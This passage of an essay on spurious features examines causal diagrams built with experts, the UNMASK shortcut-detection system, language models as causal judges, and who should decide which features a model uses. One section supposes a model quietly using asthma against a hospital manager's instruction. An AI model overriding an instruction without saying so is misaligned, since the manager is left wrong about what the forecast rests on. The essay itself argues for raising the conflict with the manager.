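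People seem to agree easily when they can watch the causes at work. *Urinary tract infections in children* describes how specialists in emergency medicine, microbiology, kidney disease and other fields built a diagram together. They found many of the links intuitive and uncontroversial because these often connected visible events in a clear order, and they needed no formal procedure to reach consensus. They also started from a smaller team's draft, which may have made agreement easier. The asthma pattern is a harder case because its explanation lay in what patients and hospitals did before and after the recorded event.

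There is also no standard way to consult domain experts. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, a review of methods, found limited information on how to do this and recommended reading earlier studies first, then discussing the candidate causes with a group.

### When a mistaken belief is the cause

In some tasks, a user's causal beliefs matter even if they are false. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Feder, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) considers a video service that predicts whether a viewer will watch a film. The viewer sees a description and a score, such as "a 92% match". One viewer takes a high score as a sign that the film suits them, while another suspects that the film's makers paid for the score.

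The service is trying to predict viewers' choices, which depend partly on the viewers' beliefs. The researchers therefore argue that the only true causal graph here is the one in the viewer's head. They prove that two viewers can generate the same data and still need different predictors once conditions change, because the viewers hold different beliefs about what causes what. As with the two-bit data, the training data alone can't determine which predictor to use, and here the problem arises for each user.

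The knowledge required is modest, though. To choose between the two penalties that Veitch and colleagues derived, the service only needs to know the direction of causation between a viewer's choice and what the viewer sees. In the experiments, even a rough guess at this improved predictions under new conditions, while a wrong model of the user could make them poor. The value of a rough guess doesn't excuse mistaken beliefs in general. For example, a doctor's theory about asthma affects whom the hospital admits, but it doesn't change what happens in the patient's lungs.

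### Software that looks for shortcuts

*UNMASK*, by Ravuru and Srivastava, is a recent attempt to do without human annotation. It works in four stages:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. The system removes duplicates, repairs faulty programs and keeps patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.
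3. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label, and a second language model checks the result. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label drops enough, the system concludes that the classifier relies on the pattern.
4. The programs then sort the training data into groups, and retraining balances them.

The system started with 625 candidate patterns for pairs of sentences and kept ten. BERT relied on nine of these, and a stronger model, RoBERTa, relied on six. The strongest correlation in the list, between "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, had no reliable effect on either model, so a model may not rely on a shortcut that exists in the data. Retraining raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, the set of trick sentences, by up to 12.6 points. A full run cost about $10.

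In a collection of online comments labeled as toxic or not, the system rediscovered words for six of the eight demographic groups that annotators had marked by hand. With BERT, retraining raised accuracy on the worst-performing group to 71.8%, compared with a published 70.1% for the same method with hand-labeled groups. This spares developers real work, because the system would have listed religion and sexual orientation even for a developer who had never thought about either.

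But the list also contained derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which had the largest effect on the classifier of all ten patterns. It is strange to call these words spurious, since an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic. When the system found no exploited shortcuts in film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava explained that words like "terrible" express what the task measures, and the same seems true of "idiot" in a toxic comment. One could still defend the label on the grounds that a model that depends on these words will miss abuse that avoids them.

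The first-stage prompt determines what counts as spurious. It defines a spurious pattern as a superficial, non-causal one that is "not logically necessary for the classification" and that comes from how people collected or annotated the data. GPT-4o applies this definition using a description of the task that a person wrote. The later stages test whether the pattern predicts the label and whether the classifier uses it, but a legitimate feature would also pass both tests. In human preferences between chatbot answers, the first two stages found that the strongest pattern in the safety category was an apologetic refusal, which can be a superficial cue or the right answer depending on the request.

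Ravuru and Srivastava say that the system also can't find shortcuts that nobody can write as a simple program, such as topic or style. So automatic detection helps most with the problem that *Post hoc Explanations* found, that people don't think of the feature. It helps much less with deciding whether to ignore a feature once somebody has pointed it out.

### Asking a language model what causes what

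A language model is trained on far more medical text than most users have read, and they could consult it about causes. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) tested one on benchmark networks in which earlier researchers had specified the causal links between variables. The model averaged 93.3% accuracy in identifying which way a link ran, but 66.4% in identifying whether two variables were linked at all. On one network, its accuracy on the latter task was only 43.9%.

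Some of these errors are debatable. In a medical network called Alarm, a kinked breathing tube has no causal relationship with a pulmonary shunt, a condition in which blood passes through the lungs without picking up oxygen. The paper concedes that a link would be a reasonable answer from a language model, because a kinked tube affects ventilation. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), which tests language models as judges of direct causal links, acknowledges a similar problem with its own scoring. Its reference graphs may reflect the experts' choices about how finely to divide causes, and there are no estimates of how well annotators would agree, so a link scored as wrong may be real. The paper also couldn't rule out that some of the graphs were in the models' training data.

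The gap between the two kinds of question matters more here than the exact figures. Disputes about spurious features are rarely about the direction of a link. The open question about the asthma patients was which links exist, specifically whether asthma lowered the risk only through the treatment that came with it.

Combining several judgements might help. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) gives a template for questioning language models as simulated experts. Each simulated expert rates its belief, from −10 to 10, that one factor is upstream of another, directly or through other variables, and then reviews its doubtful answers. Allowing for indirect influence avoids some of the trouble with the kinked tube. But averaging removes only the errors that the experts don't share, and language models trained on much the same text probably share many.

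Even a perfect causal graph wouldn't show how likely something is to change, which was the deciding factor in the break-even calculation. A language model can't look up whether a particular hospital is about to replace its X-ray machines. It can ask, or suggest what would break the pattern and let somebody at the hospital judge how likely that is. A user who couldn't have come up with the intensive-care explanation could probably still confirm it.

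### When the model may question the instruction

If a model knows more than the user about causes, it could notice that an instruction to ignore a feature is a mistake. Its developers then have to decide whether it should obey anyway. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

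This still leaves some room for interpretation. OpenAI adds that the preamble should help when it is unclear how to apply the document.

A clear instruction can still work against its own purpose. Suppose a hospital manager wants a forecast of next month's pneumonia deaths and tells the model to ignore asthma, having heard that a famous model got asthma wrong. Asthma is useful for this forecast, so following the instruction will make it less accurate. If the model uses asthma anyway without saying so, the forecast will be more accurate, but the manager will be wrong about what it is based on. The best response is to point out the conflict and ask the manager how to proceed. This is possible only if the model has information about the forecast's purpose and someone is available to answer. Nobody is available when a program sends thousands of records through a model overnight.

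FIT rewards the model for following instructions, even an instruction to use a stereotype, so training gives it no incentive to object. This makes the model's behaviour easier to predict, but it also leaves the user's mistakes uncorrected. A model that uses its own judgement takes some of the burden off users who know little, at the expense of giving knowledgeable users less say in the decision.

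### Who knows what, and who may decide

No single group has all the knowledge, and having knowledge doesn't by itself give a group the right to decide. The table is a rough guide, and individuals will differ.

| Who | Usually knows | Often doesn't know | May decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | What the prediction is for, and what is about to change locally | Which features the model uses and how well they predict | The purpose, and which permitted features to use for it |
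| Developer | The training data and the model's measured accuracy | Conditions where people will use the model | The default behaviour, and which features a user can switch off |
| Domain expert | Why a pattern exists and what could break it | What the model has learned | Little by authority alone, but others should defer on causes |
| Regulator | The law, and problems reported from many places | The details of one dataset or clinic | Which features nobody may use |
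| Affected people | How they behave and how others treat them | The statistics, and often that a model is involved at all | Often nothing formally, although they bear the errors |

Authority can settle whether a feature is spurious only under some meanings of the word. A regulator can forbid a feature by announcing it, but nobody can make a feature stable or causal that way. Bell and Wang say that the correlations a model should use depend on what its developer intends. That is a fair account of relevance, since somebody has to define the task, but a developer who intends a model to work in Indiana may still be wrong about what will work there.

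The people a model makes predictions about are the easiest to leave out, and they can know things that the others don't. People with asthma, for example, could have said that they seek help early. Some health researchers now ask patients what they know. *Building causal models in pain research* describes a project that drew three causal diagrams, one from published studies, one from researchers and one from people living with chronic pain, and combined them. *Reflection on modern methods* reports on a workshop about online medical consultations in England, where patients drew diagrams with health professionals, researchers, the officials who commission services and people from industry.

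Because developers, experts and users know different things, focus instructions may work better if all three contribute than if the user writes them alone. In the two-bit example, a developer could tell the user that relying on the colour adds ten points of accuracy while it stays reliable and lowers it by 65 points if it reverses, so the colour is worth ignoring if the chance of a reversal is above about 13%. An expert could explain what might cause a reversal, and the user could say whether any of that is likely. This takes more work than just writing an instruction, and it is worthwhile mainly for models that many people will use or that can do serious harm.

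Better information doesn't settle how to weigh one kind of error against another. In one test on toxic comments, *UNMASK* compared its patterns with a simpler list of single words, using the same retraining method. For all eight demographic groups, the classifier retrained with the patterns was more accurate on harmless comments that mentioned the group and less accurate on toxic ones. Fewer innocent posts about a minority would disappear, but more abuse of that minority would stay up. The developers can measure this trade-off precisely, but the people in those groups have to live with both kinds of error and have a better claim to say which is worse, though they may not agree with one another.
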